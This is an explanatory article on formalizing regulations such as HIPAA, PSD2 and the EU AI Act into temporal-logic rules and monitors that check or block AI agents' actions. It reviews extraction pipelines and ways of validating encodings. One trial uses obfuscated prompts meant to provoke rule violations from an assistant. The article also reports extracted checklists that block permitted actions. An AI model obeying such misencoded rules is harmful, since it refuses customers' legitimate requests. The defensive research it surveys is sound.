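# Turning regulations, incident reports and professional codes into machine-checkable constraints for AI agents

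## What makes a rule checkable by a machine?

A constraint is machine-checkable if a program can tell, without human judgement, whether a system's actions satisfy or violate it. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to derive such constraints from texts written for people, starting with tax and nationality statutes and later including clinical guidelines and traffic codes. They use "formalization" to mean both translating a text into a formal language and the resulting translation. This work is now also applied to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as calling software tools or steering a vehicle. An agent that makes payments or renews prescriptions works in a field with many written rules, and whoever deploys it wants to catch violations before the money is sent or the medicine is dispensed.

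Some rules are nearly checkable as they stand. A program given a car's speed and the posted limit can compare the two numbers. It can't check "drive with due care" this way, because applying the word "due" to a new case takes judgement, a property that legal theorists call open texture. Most rules lie between these two. A program can check such a rule only if somebody can state it exactly and the program can get the facts that the exact statement mentions.

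### A bank's agent and its trace

Suppose a bank lets an agent handle customers' requests. The agent can authenticate a customer, look up a balance and make a transfer. The bank's rule is that the agent must authenticate the customer before making a transfer.

To check this rule, a program needs a trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's actions and the states it passed through. It also needs predicates, which are named statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the customer is authenticated". Two predicates are enough here. A is true at a step where the customer passes authentication, and T is true at a step where the agent makes a transfer. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it unfolds and reports or blocks violations.

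A and T each concern a single step, while the rule relates one step to another. Temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens, fills that gap. Computer scientists first proposed its linear form as a way to specify concurrent programs, and defined it on traces that never end. An agent's task does end, so the version that matters here is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give exact truth conditions for its operators, which come to this in words:

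- □φ ("always φ") is true at a step if φ is true there and at every later step up to the last.
- ◇φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ is true at that step or at some later one, the last included.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ is true at that step or some later one, and φ is true at every step from the current one up to, but not including, the step where ψ is true.

With ¬ for "not", the bank's rule becomes ¬((¬A) U T). The inner part, (¬A) U T, describes a breach, in which a transfer happens with no authentication at any earlier step. The outer ¬ forbids that breach. The general pattern, no P2 before P1, is ¬((¬P1) U P2), which specialists in process modelling call precedence.

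| Trace | Is (¬A) U T true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| authenticate, transfer | No: A comes before the transfer | Satisfied |
| transfer, authenticate | Yes: nothing comes before the transfer | Violated |
| balance, transfer | Yes: the only earlier step lacks A | Violated |
| balance | No: there is no transfer | Satisfied |
| authenticate, transfer, transfer | No: A comes before both transfers | Satisfied |

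A monitor for this formula needs to track only whether A has been true yet, and it can stop a forbidden transfer when the agent attempts it.

### A formula that looks right and is too weak

In the last row of the table, one authentication covers two transfers, and it would cover two hundred. The English sentence "authenticate the customer before a transfer" doesn't specify whether that is acceptable. Under Article 4(1) of EU Regulation 2018/389 (text on EUR-Lex), a payment provider may accept an authentication code only once when the payer uses it to initiate an electronic payment. If the provider applies this form of authentication to both transfers, it cannot accept the first transfer's code for the second. The formula is therefore weaker than its source, although it runs without error and gives the expected verdict on the four simplest traces. This is a silent error, meaning a formalization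 that runs and looks plausible but encodes a different rule from the source.

A stronger pattern, which De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali list as "alternate precedence" in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, requires authentication before every transfer, with no other transfer in between. It rejects the trace with two transfers, but it also rejects a trace in which a customer first obtains two codes and then uses one for each of two transfers. Article 4(1) by itself does not forbid this, so the pattern is too strict. The problem is a vocabulary gap, the lack of a predicate for something the rule depends on. Article 4(1) is about individual codes, and neither A nor T distinguishes one code from another. The bank could add a predicate C, "the code presented with this transfer is valid and unused", and require □(T → C). That formula is almost trivial, and all the difficulty is now in determining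 whether C is true.

Even specialists get such details wrong. De Giacomo and colleagues examined the standard patterns of DECLARE, a language that models business processes as sets of temporal constraints. Researchers had taken many of these patterns from logic on infinite traces. One pattern is meant only to forbid one task from directly following another. On a trace that ends, its usual formula also forbids the first task from coming last, because the formula requires a next step and there is none. The informal descriptions in the DECLARE literature had all missed this. Alternate precedence needs the same care, because every trace that ends in a transfer is a breach unless the formula's "next" counts as true by default at the final step.

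The other common pattern is response, written □(P1 → ◇P2), which means every P1 is eventually followed by P2. If the bank must send a receipt after each transfer, P1 is the transfer and P2 is the receipt. This pattern is harder to monitor. A transfer without a receipt is not yet a violation, since the receipt may still come, so the constraint stays pending until the trace ends. The monitor can block the agent from closing the task, but it cannot identify one action as the violation. The formula also sets no deadline, so a receipt sent a week late satisfies it if the trace is still open. A single receipt after two transfers also satisfies it.

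Much current work uses these two patterns. In *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract rules from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, the security rule under the American health-records law HIPAA, and a European security standard for connected home devices. They required every rule to take one of the two forms. They acknowledge that the resulting formulas test only the order of the agent's calls, not their contents, such as whether an amount stays under a limit. An agent that authenticated one customer and then paid out of another's account would therefore pass.

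### Laws, incident records, procedures and codes

The four kinds of source text differ in how much of a constraint they already state. Law states duties and prohibitions, usually with conditions and exceptions, as in the rule on authentication codes. A standard operating procedure (SOP), an organisation's written step-by-step instructions for a recurring task, lists steps in order, which is close to what temporal logic expresses. SOPs often leave out tacit knowledge, which competent practitioners have and use but have not written down, or cannot.

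An incident record describes a single failure, and somebody still has to decide what general rule would have prevented it. Suppose a bank's file describes a payment that went to a fraudster who had changed a supplier's account details the day before. The rule might require a telephone call before any payment to a changed account, impose a waiting period, or limit the amount. Professional codes contain standards, such as acting in the client's best interests. No predicate corresponds to "best interests" until someone decides what would count as evidence of it, and this is usually a bigger obstacle than the wording.

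### Measuring a translation

Researchers who extract rules from such texts report standard measures such as precision, recall and F1. Suppose a program extracts 16 rules from a regulation with 20 obligations, and a lawyer judges 12 of the rules right, each for a different obligation. Precision is the share of extracted rules that are right, 12/16, or 75%. Recall is the share of obligations that the program extracted correctly, 12/20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%, and it stays low if either is low.

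Coverage is the share of the obligations in a source that appear in at least one extracted rule, even if the rule misstates them. If each of the four wrong rules garbles a further obligation, coverage is 16/20, or 80%, although the program has captured only 60% of the obligations correctly. Some studies also count testable rules, which are extracted rules that have an objective pass-or-fail check. A rule can be a correct reading of the source and still have no such check. All of these figures depend on the reviewer. A lawyer who tried the authentication formula on the first four traces in the table, but not the fifth, would have marked it as right.

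### From hand-coded statutes to language models

The best-known early attempt is described in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). In two months of 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 without expert legal help. She translated them into Prolog, a programming language whose statements have the form "A if B and C". The team had about 150 rules running on a microcomputer and estimated that the complete act would need about 500. They handled vague terms such as "good character" with conditional answers, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. An outside assessment, COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), objects that only courts and tribunals can settle such terms with authority, so an answer that rests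 on the user's own reading may not hold up in law.

Sergot and colleagues also encountered a silent error. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. When the parents are unknown, a direct encoding cannot prove that either one qualifies, so it treats the contrary as shown and withholds citizenship, which is the opposite of what the act intends. The team rewrote the condition so that the contrary counts as shown only when both parents are known and neither qualifies.

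*Catala* (2021), which presents a newer programming language for statutes, reports that logic programming never took hold in industry or in the large organisations that run legal expert systems. It attributes this to the difficulty of translating law into code and to the social distance between lawyers and programmers. The nationality program also didn't need a trace, because it answered a question about a person's status and did not check anyone's actions.

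Medicine came closer to rules about conduct. Early systems date from the early 1980s, and *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* dates the main wave of guideline languages to the late 1990s onward. Arden Syntax, a published standard since 1992, puts each medical decision in one module. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, describe such a module as containing the context in which a rule becomes relevant, the conditions that activate it and the action that follows. PROforma, which they tested on a high blood pressure guideline, links networks of tasks over time. Its scheduling constraints keep one task from starting until another has finished, which is the precedence pattern in a different notation.

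In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated the German rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic by hand. They split each rule into a premise and a conclusion, looked for exceptions elsewhere in the code, and added the negated exceptions to the premise. The "keep right" rule therefore applies unless an exception holds, such as dense traffic on a road with several lanes.

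Language models now do much of the translating. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) returns to the British Nationality Act, using a language model to write the rules and software to compile them into formal constraints. It tests these rules on chains of exceptions that the 1986 program did not cover. Translation that took a student a summer now takes far less labour, and checking the result is now most of the work.

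### Faithful rule, true facts, obedient agent

When a bank reports that its agent "complies with the authentication rule", it makes three claims, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

One condition is that the constraint states what the source states. The precedence formula fails this condition because it lets one authentication cover any number of transfers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and calls this translation step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the meaning of the original. These figures come from planning problems, not statutes, and the review gives most of its main findings its lowest grade of certainty, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in law.

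Checking a rule also assumes that its predicates are true whenever the monitor records them as true. If a thief with a stolen phone passes authentication, A is true in the trace even though the customer is somewhere else, and even a correct formula can give the wrong verdict. Esterle and colleagues' method separates codification, the logical form of a rule, from concretization, the calculation that decides whether a predicate such as "dense traffic" holds. Running their rules on recorded traffic exposed errors in the predicates.

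The remaining claim is that the agent obeys the rule, either on its own or because a monitor blocks violations. Song and colleagues gave each model they tested the full regulation but left the safety steps out of the user's request. In the smart-home tasks, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, passed 75% of the time when the request spelled out a procedure and 28% when it gave only a goal. To pass, a model had to finish the task as well as follow the rules, so part of that drop may come from failing to finish the task.

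## How is a clause of a regulation turned into a checkable rule?

Whether a constraint matches its source depends on the method used to derive it. Most recent systems work in a series of steps, called a pipeline. A program splits the document into passages and selects those that seem to contain duties. A language model turns each duty into a record with fixed fields, such as who must act and under what conditions, and a second model checks the record for faults and repairs them. Later steps merge duplicates, search for contradictions and mark the rules that a program could test.

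*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents Policy→Tests, a pipeline with all of these steps, and compares its output with human work. One of the test documents was HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs how American hospitals and insurers use health information. The rule's marketing clause, 45 CFR 164.508(a)(3), is short enough to follow through every step and has enough qualifiers to show how they get lost.

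### The clause and its definition

*Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a "covered entity", such as a hospital or health insurer, to obtain a patient's authorization for any use or disclosure of their health information for marketing. The only exceptions are face-to-face communication by the entity and a promotional gift of nominal value from it. If a third party pays the entity for the marketing, the authorization must say so. The clause opens with "Notwithstanding any provision of this subpart", so it overrides nearly every other provision in the subpart.

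A different section, 164.501, defines "marketing." As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Definitions* (2026), from the government's continuously updated online edition, describes it as a communication that encourages people to buy or use a product or service. The definition excludes some messages, and the exclusions have their own conditions.

In the notation of temporal logic the duty is short, with ∨ for "or":

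□(M → (V ∨ F ∨ G))

At every step, if the agent uses health information for marketing (M), then a valid authorization covers that use (V), or the communication is face to face (F), or it is a gift of nominal value (G). Most of the difficulty is inside M. With ∧ for "and", a message counts as marketing when this holds:

E ∧ ¬(D ∧ C) ∧ ¬(T ∧ ¬P)

- E: the message encourages recipients to buy or use a product or service.
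- D: it concerns a drug that the patient is currently prescribed, as a refill reminder does.
- C: any payment the entity receives for the message is reasonably related to the cost of making it.
- T: it serves treatment, care coordination or one of a few similar purposes.
- P: a third party whose product the message describes pays the entity to make it.

P is nested inside two negations. A hospital may write to patients about an alternative therapy without authorization, but if the therapy's maker pays for the letter, the letter counts as marketing again.

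V also covers several unstated conditions. A valid authorization needs, among other things, a description of the information, a purpose, an expiry date or event, a signature and, where it applies, the statement about third-party payment. It stops being valid once the entity knows that the patient has revoked it.

### Splitting the text and finding the duty

Datla and colleagues tried three ways of splitting a document. Splitting by sentence produced rules that lacked qualifiers from the surrounding text, overlapping windows of sentences produced many duplicates, and whole paragraphs worked best. But a regulation's layout can still cause errors when splitting by paragraph. The two marketing exceptions are on separate lettered lines, and neither contains "must", "may" or "except". If the splitter treats each line as a paragraph, the exceptions look like noun phrases unconnected to any rule.

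The next step, which is optional in Policy→Tests, keeps passages with signs of a duty, such as words of obligation, deadlines and exception cues, and gives less weight to definitions. This saves money, but here it would tend to discard section 164.501, which determines whether the duty applies. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a pipeline that works around this problem. It goes through the 90 paragraphs of a bank's corporate lending principles and also skips those that only define terms, but while extracting a rule, the model can call tools that look up definitions, cross-referenced sections and the bank's 16 formal policy exceptions.

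Such a tool only helps if something prompts the model to use it. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) measured how well a pipeline finds cross-references in the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and its AI Act. Precision was 99.5% for the GDPR and 100% for the AI Act, and recall was 84.5% and 87.4%. One reference it missed was the phrase "paragraphs 1 and 2" in Article 14 of the GDPR, which names no article. The marketing clause is harder still because it cites section 164.501 for the meaning of financial remuneration but uses the word "marketing" with no citation, so even a perfect cross-reference finder would not flag that word.

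A pipeline can also find an outdated version of a definition. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still has guidance online, *Marketing*, whose text dates from 2003 and explains an older definition, under which a treatment message is not marketing even if a third party pays for it. A rule built on that page would let the hospital send its paid letter without authorization.

### Filling the fields

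A Policy→Tests record has fields for the actor, the kind of data, the context, the hazard, conditions, exceptions, the requirement and the evidence, plus a citation to the source. A faithful record of the marketing clause would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Covered entity |
| Condition | It uses or discloses health information for marketing, as section 164.501 defines the term |
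| Exceptions | Face-to-face communication by the entity; promotional gift of nominal value from the entity |
| Requirement | Obtain a valid authorization, which states any third-party payment |
| Evidence | The authorization document |

The record can list exceptions, but it has no separate field for an exception to an exception, such as P. It also has no field for definitions. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes an earlier pipeline that turns policy documents into temporal-logic rules and includes a definitions field so that each policy can stand alone. The schema printed in the appendix of *Executable Governance for AI* is less complete than the one described in its main text. The printed schema has no fields for conditions or exceptions and does not allow extra fields, although the paper reports scores for both conditions and exceptions.

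Another problem is recording how one rule relates to the others. In *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) formalized large parts of HIPAA by hand, including section 164.508. They separated permitting norms, which allow a disclosure *if* a condition holds, from restricting norms, which allow it *only if* a condition holds. A disclosure complies when it satisfies at least one permitting norm and every restricting norm. The marketing clause is a restricting norm. Another section, 164.506, permits a covered entity to use health information for its own "health care operations". If the rules are stored as a flat list of records, a program could treat that permission as sufficient without checking the marketing clause.

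DeYoung and colleagues also had to add purposes to their logic, because whether privacy law allows a disclosure often depends on why it was made. An agent's trace may record that it sent a letter to 400 patients but not the letter's purpose.

The table below lists the qualifiers in the marketing rule, a step at which each could disappear, and the wrong verdict that would follow.

| Qualifier | Where it can disappear | Wrong verdict |
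|---|---|---|
| The clause overrides the rest of the subpart | Field filling, which has no field for precedence | Allows marketing under a general permission |
| Face-to-face exception | Splitting, because it is on its own line | Blocks an insurance agent who offers life insurance in person |
| "Nominal value" | Field filling, if the model shortens the phrase to "promotional gift" | Allows expensive gifts |
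| The gift must come from the covered entity | Field filling, if the model drops the provider | Exempts a drug maker's gift |
| Treatment messages are not marketing | Selection of passages, which plays down definitions | Blocks an unpaid letter about another therapy |
| Paid treatment messages are marketing | Field filling, which flattens nested exceptions | Allows the paid letter |
| The authorization must state any payment | Merging, if the program treats it as a repeat of the main duty | Accepts an authorization that omits the payment |

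How much each loss matters depends on the agent. For an agent that only sends written messages, a missing face-to-face exception would not change any verdicts.

### Repair by a second model

In Policy→Tests, a language model judge checks each record for missing hazards, an empty scope, unverifiable evidence, and conflicts between the requirement and its exceptions. Another model then fixes any fault with the smallest possible edit. A marketing record that omits the gift exception has none of these faults, so it could pass.

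Datla and colleagues measured the effect of judging and repair, with mixed results. They scored each field from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched a human annotator's version. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, judging and repair raised the score for the requirement field from 0.54 to 0.56 and coverage from 0.93 to 0.94. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the requirement score fell from 0.40 to 0.27 and coverage from 0.89 to 0.80. They nevertheless write that coverage improved for both models.

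*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a pipeline that takes an airline's customer-service policy and the list of tools an agent can call. A model separates the tools that change data from those that only read it, writes a checklist for each tool that changes data, and puts the general rules in a separate file. A reviewing model then compares each checklist with the policy and catches errors in roughly 5–10% of cases. Kang, Yu and Hwang checked the finished checklists by hand and found an error the reviewing model had missed: gold members in business class were allowed three free bags, but the policy gives them four. They point out that agreement between two language models is not independent validation.

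Other pipelines rely less on a second model. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) has five phases, each aimed at a particular failure, such as missed guidance or several obligations bundled into one rule. The last uses ordinary code to look for rules with no basis in the source and source passages with no rule. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a language model drafts executable rules from Article 6 of the GDPR and experts review them. An expert could notice that a definition is missing, which is hard for a reviewer that sees only the record and its passage.

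### Merging duplicates and looking for contradictions

Policy→Tests first merges records whose fields match, then records whose wording is very similar. Datla and colleagues give an example from Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act. One rule required providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias. Another required them to record why they needed sensitive data and why alternatives would not work. The program merged the two into one obligation, which is debatable because a provider could write down reasons without verifying anything. In the experiment with GPT-5-mini, adding the merging step reduced coverage from 0.94 to 0.89.

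To find contradictions, the pipeline can translate rules into logical constraints and pass them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold together. The solver flags cases where one rule requires something that an overlapping rule forbids. It would not flag a marketing rule that has lost its exceptions, because a rule that is too strict can still be consistent with the others. An optional check paraphrases the source clause slightly and tests whether the extracted rule changes between requiring and forbidding.

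In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) make formal checking part of the drafting. One component generates policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, and another criticises them and runs Cedar's own analyser, which can detect policies that conflict or have no effect. Like the solver in Policy→Tests, the analyser compares the formal policies with each other and cannot check whether they match the English.

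### Deciding which rules are testable

Next, a language model decides whether each rule is testable and what evidence a check would use. The evidence can include logs, configuration files, access records and attestations, which are people's statements that they did something, so some testable rules can't be checked from an agent's trace alone. Of the 427 rules that Policy→Tests kept, only 50 were testable by inspecting a system's inputs and outputs, and 31 of those came from HIPAA. For these 50, the pipeline also wrote sample prompts, some that should pass and some meant to provoke a violation.

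A program can easily test part of the marketing clause by looking for a signature and comparing an expiry date with today's. But "nominal value" needs a threshold that the clause doesn't give, and "reasonably related" needs an accountant or a lawyer. Even "currently being prescribed" depends on guidance outside the regulation. HHS extends the refill exclusion to prescriptions that lapsed within the last 90 days, a number that isn't in section 164.501. HHS's *Do communications about specific adjunctive drugs related to the currently prescribed drug* rules out drugs that merely accompany the prescribed one.

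*Executable Governance for AI* rates 85.7% of its HIPAA rules as testable, but a rule that sounds testable can still depend on judgement. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) checks a formalized policy against a record of events and leaves subjective conditions for a human auditor. In one example, whoever receives a person's request for information must supply it within 30 days. A patient asks for her medical record and gets a reply eight days later. After the program has used everything in the log, three subjective conditions remain: whether the message contained her record, and whether replying was infeasible at each of two earlier moments. Even one such condition can stop a monitor from reaching a verdict.

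### How close Policy→Tests came to human work

Datla and colleagues name four documents: Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, on high-risk AI systems; parts of the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute; the HIPAA Privacy Rule; and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI. Span F1 in the table measures how well the pipeline found the passages that human annotators had marked. Field similarity measures how closely, on average, the contents of the records match the annotators' versions.

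| Document | Rules extracted | After merging | Testable | Coverage | Span F1 | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 63 | 51 | 33.3% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 122 | 117 | 43.6% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 94 | 77 | 85.7% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 196 | 140 | 75.0% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Total as reported | 522 | 427 | 58.8% | | | |

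The rows don't add up to the totals because the four documents account for only 475 extracted rules and 385 after merging. The remaining 42 merged rules come from a fifth source, which appears in the description of the human annotations but not among the named documents. Without that source, the testable share is 62%.

The gap between the EU articles and HIPAA is consistent with what DeYoung and colleagues found when they formalized privacy laws by hand. They could formalize sections that regulate particular disclosures, but not provisions such as the one in the American financial privacy law that requires agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for security. Many duties in HIPAA's Privacy Rule are tied to events and documents that leave a record.

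The paper's abstract describes the generated rules as closely matching strong human baselines, both in finding passages and in stating rules. The scores for finding passages give some support to the first claim, but the field similarities of 0.24 to 0.30 do not support the second. Coverage and span F1 reward a rule for citing the right passage, regardless of what the rule says, so a record that cited the marketing clause but dropped both exceptions would count as a success on both measures.

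The scoring may explain some of the low similarity. If passages that the pipeline missed count as zero in the average, dividing by coverage gives an estimated similarity of still only 0.34 to 0.44 for the passages it found. A language model scores most fields and may mark down harmless paraphrases. There is also no human score to compare with. Two annotators agreed well on which passages contain rules (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less well on who the actors are (0.63 on a similar scale). The paper gives no agreement figure for requirements, conditions or exceptions, so people may differ on those too.

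Other details make the human baseline look less independent than the abstract implies. The reviewers worked on clauses sampled from the pipeline's own candidates, so a duty that the early filter discarded would probably never count as missed. For every document, the human set also contains exactly as many rules as the pipeline produced after merging, which is unlikely if people wrote their rules separately. The table's F1 of 0.79 for the EU articles can't be right as defined, because coverage here is the same as recall, and a recall of 0.55 limits F1 to 0.71 even if every prediction is correct. None of these comparisons uses an outside record of how a rule applies, such as decided cases.

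The pipeline still costs much less than manual annotation. It processed the four documents for about $20, taking half an hour to three hours for each. Experienced annotators would need 32 to 51 hours at five to eight minutes per rule.

### A small trial with an assistant

Datla and colleagues also tested whether such rules change what an assistant says. They encoded three HIPAA-derived rules as output filters: use health information only as HIPAA permits, do not use genetic information for insurance underwriting, and disclose payment for marketing. They compared the assistant with and without the filters on 60 prompts, split equally among plain prompts, obfuscated prompts, and compositional prompts, which combined several elements. A language model judged each response against a written description of the rule.

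The overall violation rate fell from 0.34 to 0.05. It fell from 0.58 to 0.08 on the obfuscated prompts, from 0.42 to 0.06 on the compositional ones, and from 0.02 to zero on the plain ones. Each group has 20 prompts, so a single run can only give multiples of 0.05. Most of these rates must therefore be averages over something the paper doesn't describe, perhaps repeated runs.

The drop is large, but the trial covers only three of the 427 rules, all of which a filter can test on text alone. The results don't include the rate of wrongly refused requests. The judge also worked from the extracted rules, not the regulation, so following a misread rule would count as compliance. The marketing rule may be one such misreading. If it derives from 164.508(a)(3), the law requires the patient's authorization to mention the payment. An assistant that mentioned the payment in its message but relied on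 an authorization that omitted it would satisfy the rule as named and still break the law.

### Errors that recur

Datla and colleagues list the errors that remain despite their safeguards, but don't report how often each occurs. Qualifiers become weaker or disappear. Scope errors occur when the words that determine a rule's scope are in another passage. Nested exceptions, double negations, unclear time limits and rules that bind several parties also cause errors. The fixed fields can blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". Section 164.508 is a good test of this because under it a valid authorization "may contain elements or information in addition" to the required ones. A monitor that treated "may" as "shall" would reject every authorization that contained only what the law requires.

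Kang and colleagues divided the 167-line airline policy into 43 requirements and found that the checklists stated 34 exactly, eight partly and one not at all. The missing one forbids a change of cabin after the passenger has flown any part of the trip. Of the 48 checklist items they examined, five were stricter than the policy in some respect, and two of those five had no basis in it. One of those two turned a description of how long refunds take into something the agent must announce before acting. Apart from the omission, the errors tend to make the checklists block too much. These results are much better than the Policy→Tests field scores suggest for regulations, but a short customer-service policy is an easier text, and Kang and colleagues were grading their own system.

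Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, looked for a different kind of error, rules that cannot work once a program enforces them literally. Their pipeline extracts each policy five times, keeps what most runs agree on, and checks every candidate against the list of tools available to the agent. It reduced 79 candidates from an airline policy to 10 rules, and 53 from a retail policy to 5. Most of the candidates removed were repeats across the five runs, but 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones had structural defects. One retail rule required authentication before any action, which blocked the tools that perform authentication. Some airline rules required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. The problem persisted with a stronger model, where six of 91 candidates depended on information that the relevant tool does not take.

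In earlier versions of NOMOS, the model sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case. Yu and colleagues stopped this by having the model only complete the phrase "block when" with conditions from a fixed list. Ordinary code then determines whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. The structural checks still don't test whether a condition matches the clause's meaning. For example, a telecom policy required agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the pipeline produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every structural check, and Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations that had ended well, where this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

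## How can anyone tell whether an encoded rule states the law correctly?

Yu and colleagues caught their reversed billing rule by replaying it over conversations that had ended well. Encoded law seldom gets this kind of check. Usually someone reads the statute, writes down what they think are the right answers for a set of cases, and counts how often the program matches them. If that person and the program's author misread the statute in the same way, the program scores well despite being wrong.

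This matters more because statutes can have more than one reading. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) write that people who turned law into code long treated the job as literal translation, and that recent research questions this. Some of the evidence comes from giving several coders the same text.

### Three coders and one Copyright Act

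Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, had three legally trained research assistants encode parts of the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week, each worked alone on the fair-dealing exceptions, which allow some uses of a work without permission. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, then worked alone on other sections. The overlap between two coders' terms averaged 4% in the first week and 58% in the second, but the overlap between their rules rose only from 0% to 1%.

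These figures overstate the disagreement because the comparison program matched strings of text. It counted coders as disagreeing if they spelled a term differently, or if one wrote "If A or B, then C" as one rule and another wrote it as two. After the team tidied names and structure by hand, the overlap between coders rose from 40% in the first week to 85% in the second for terms, and from 17% to 39% for rules. The sections also differed between the weeks, so the meeting may not explain the whole rise.

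Some of the remaining differences were about law. Section 40 covers fair dealing for "research or study". One coder made this a single predicate, while another treated research and study as separate activities, as an Australian court has done. Section 40(2) lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard. Two coders recorded them as obligations, but the third recorded them as plain statements, so ignoring them is not a breach in that version.

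Witt and colleagues conclude that an encoding is one interpretation of a statute, and that in Australia only the courts can settle what the statute means. Australian courts don't give advice before there is a real dispute, so a coder who is unsure can't ask them.

### Searching for cases on which encodings disagree

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, turn this kind of disagreement into a check. They gave the text of ten EU provisions to nine language models and got 90 formalizations. Each is a tree with facts at the bottom, logical operators such as "and" and "or" in the middle, and a legal consequence at the top. A language model matches the parts of different trees that stand for the same concept. Then a solver searches for facts that make this true:

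f₁ ⊕ f₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are two formalizations of the same provision, and ⊕ is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. Every solution is a case for which the two formalizations give different results.

One example is the EU directive on unfair contract terms, which protects consumers against terms they did not individually negotiate. Let P be "the supplier drafted the term in advance" and B be "the supplier cannot prove that the parties negotiated it". Kimi K2.5 required both (P ∧ B), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 accepted either (P ∨ B). The two versions disagree whenever exactly one of P and B is true. A language model turned the case where only B is true into a story about a gym manager who improvises a clause capping the gym's liability for injuries at €500, and later can't show that the new member negotiated it. A lawyer can judge that story without reading any logic. Vernie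 and Grabmair consider Kimi's version wrong because the burden of proof is a safeguard for the consumer, not an extra condition.

In another case, the models may have disagreed because the law itself is ambiguous. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits some systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. For a system sold to national police forces, four models' formalizations gave "prohibited" because they exempted law-enforcement use only if the data had been lawfully acquired. Four others gave "not prohibited" because they exempted any law-enforcement use. The European Commission's guidelines and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also differ on how to read the clause. Anyone who encodes it has to choose a reading and should record which one.

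Two formalizations can look very similar and still decide cases differently. Among the 304 pairs that shared enough structure to compare, about half disagreed on at least one set of facts, and the amount of shared structure barely correlated with the number of disagreements (rank correlation 0.09). NeuroSTAR, a system for traffic rules, also compares candidate formulas with each other.

The search can't find an error that every formalization shares. Kimi and GLM-5.1 both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of "not individually negotiated", although the directive makes it only one way for a term to qualify. The models also received each article without the definitions, guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult, so some of the disagreements might disappear with more context.

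### Tests that miss the error

Test cases have the same weakness if the person or model that wrote the rule also wrote the tests. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four short English rules into executable code, and three of the translations contained silent errors.

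The first rule was that people who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, must leave the room. GPT-4's function returned "true" for everybody. It came with four tests, and "true" was the right answer in three of them. Only the fourth, about a woman who wore a tie and was not blond, could expose the error. Wiles saw the output and didn't notice the error.

Another rule required a manager's secretary to note down whatever the manager was obliged to do. In one test, GPT-4 wrote in a comment that the expected result was no obligation, because the man was not a manager, but the code imposed the obligation anyway. The third faulty translation was of a rule that satellites must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away.

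Wiles found all three errors only while preparing the 2026 paper. This shows that a motivated author can see a failed test and accept it anyway, but four made-up sentences and an old model are too little evidence to tell how often such errors happen now.

The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes larger experiments on SNAP and Medicaid, the American food-assistance and health-insurance programmes for people on low incomes. A Georgetown University team finished the experiments, which covered seven states, in early 2025. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in a template of eligibility rules for each state. Without policy documents, it got every citizenship and work requirement right but every income and asset limit wrong. The limits vary between states, and the model gave much better answers once it could retrieve the states' documents.

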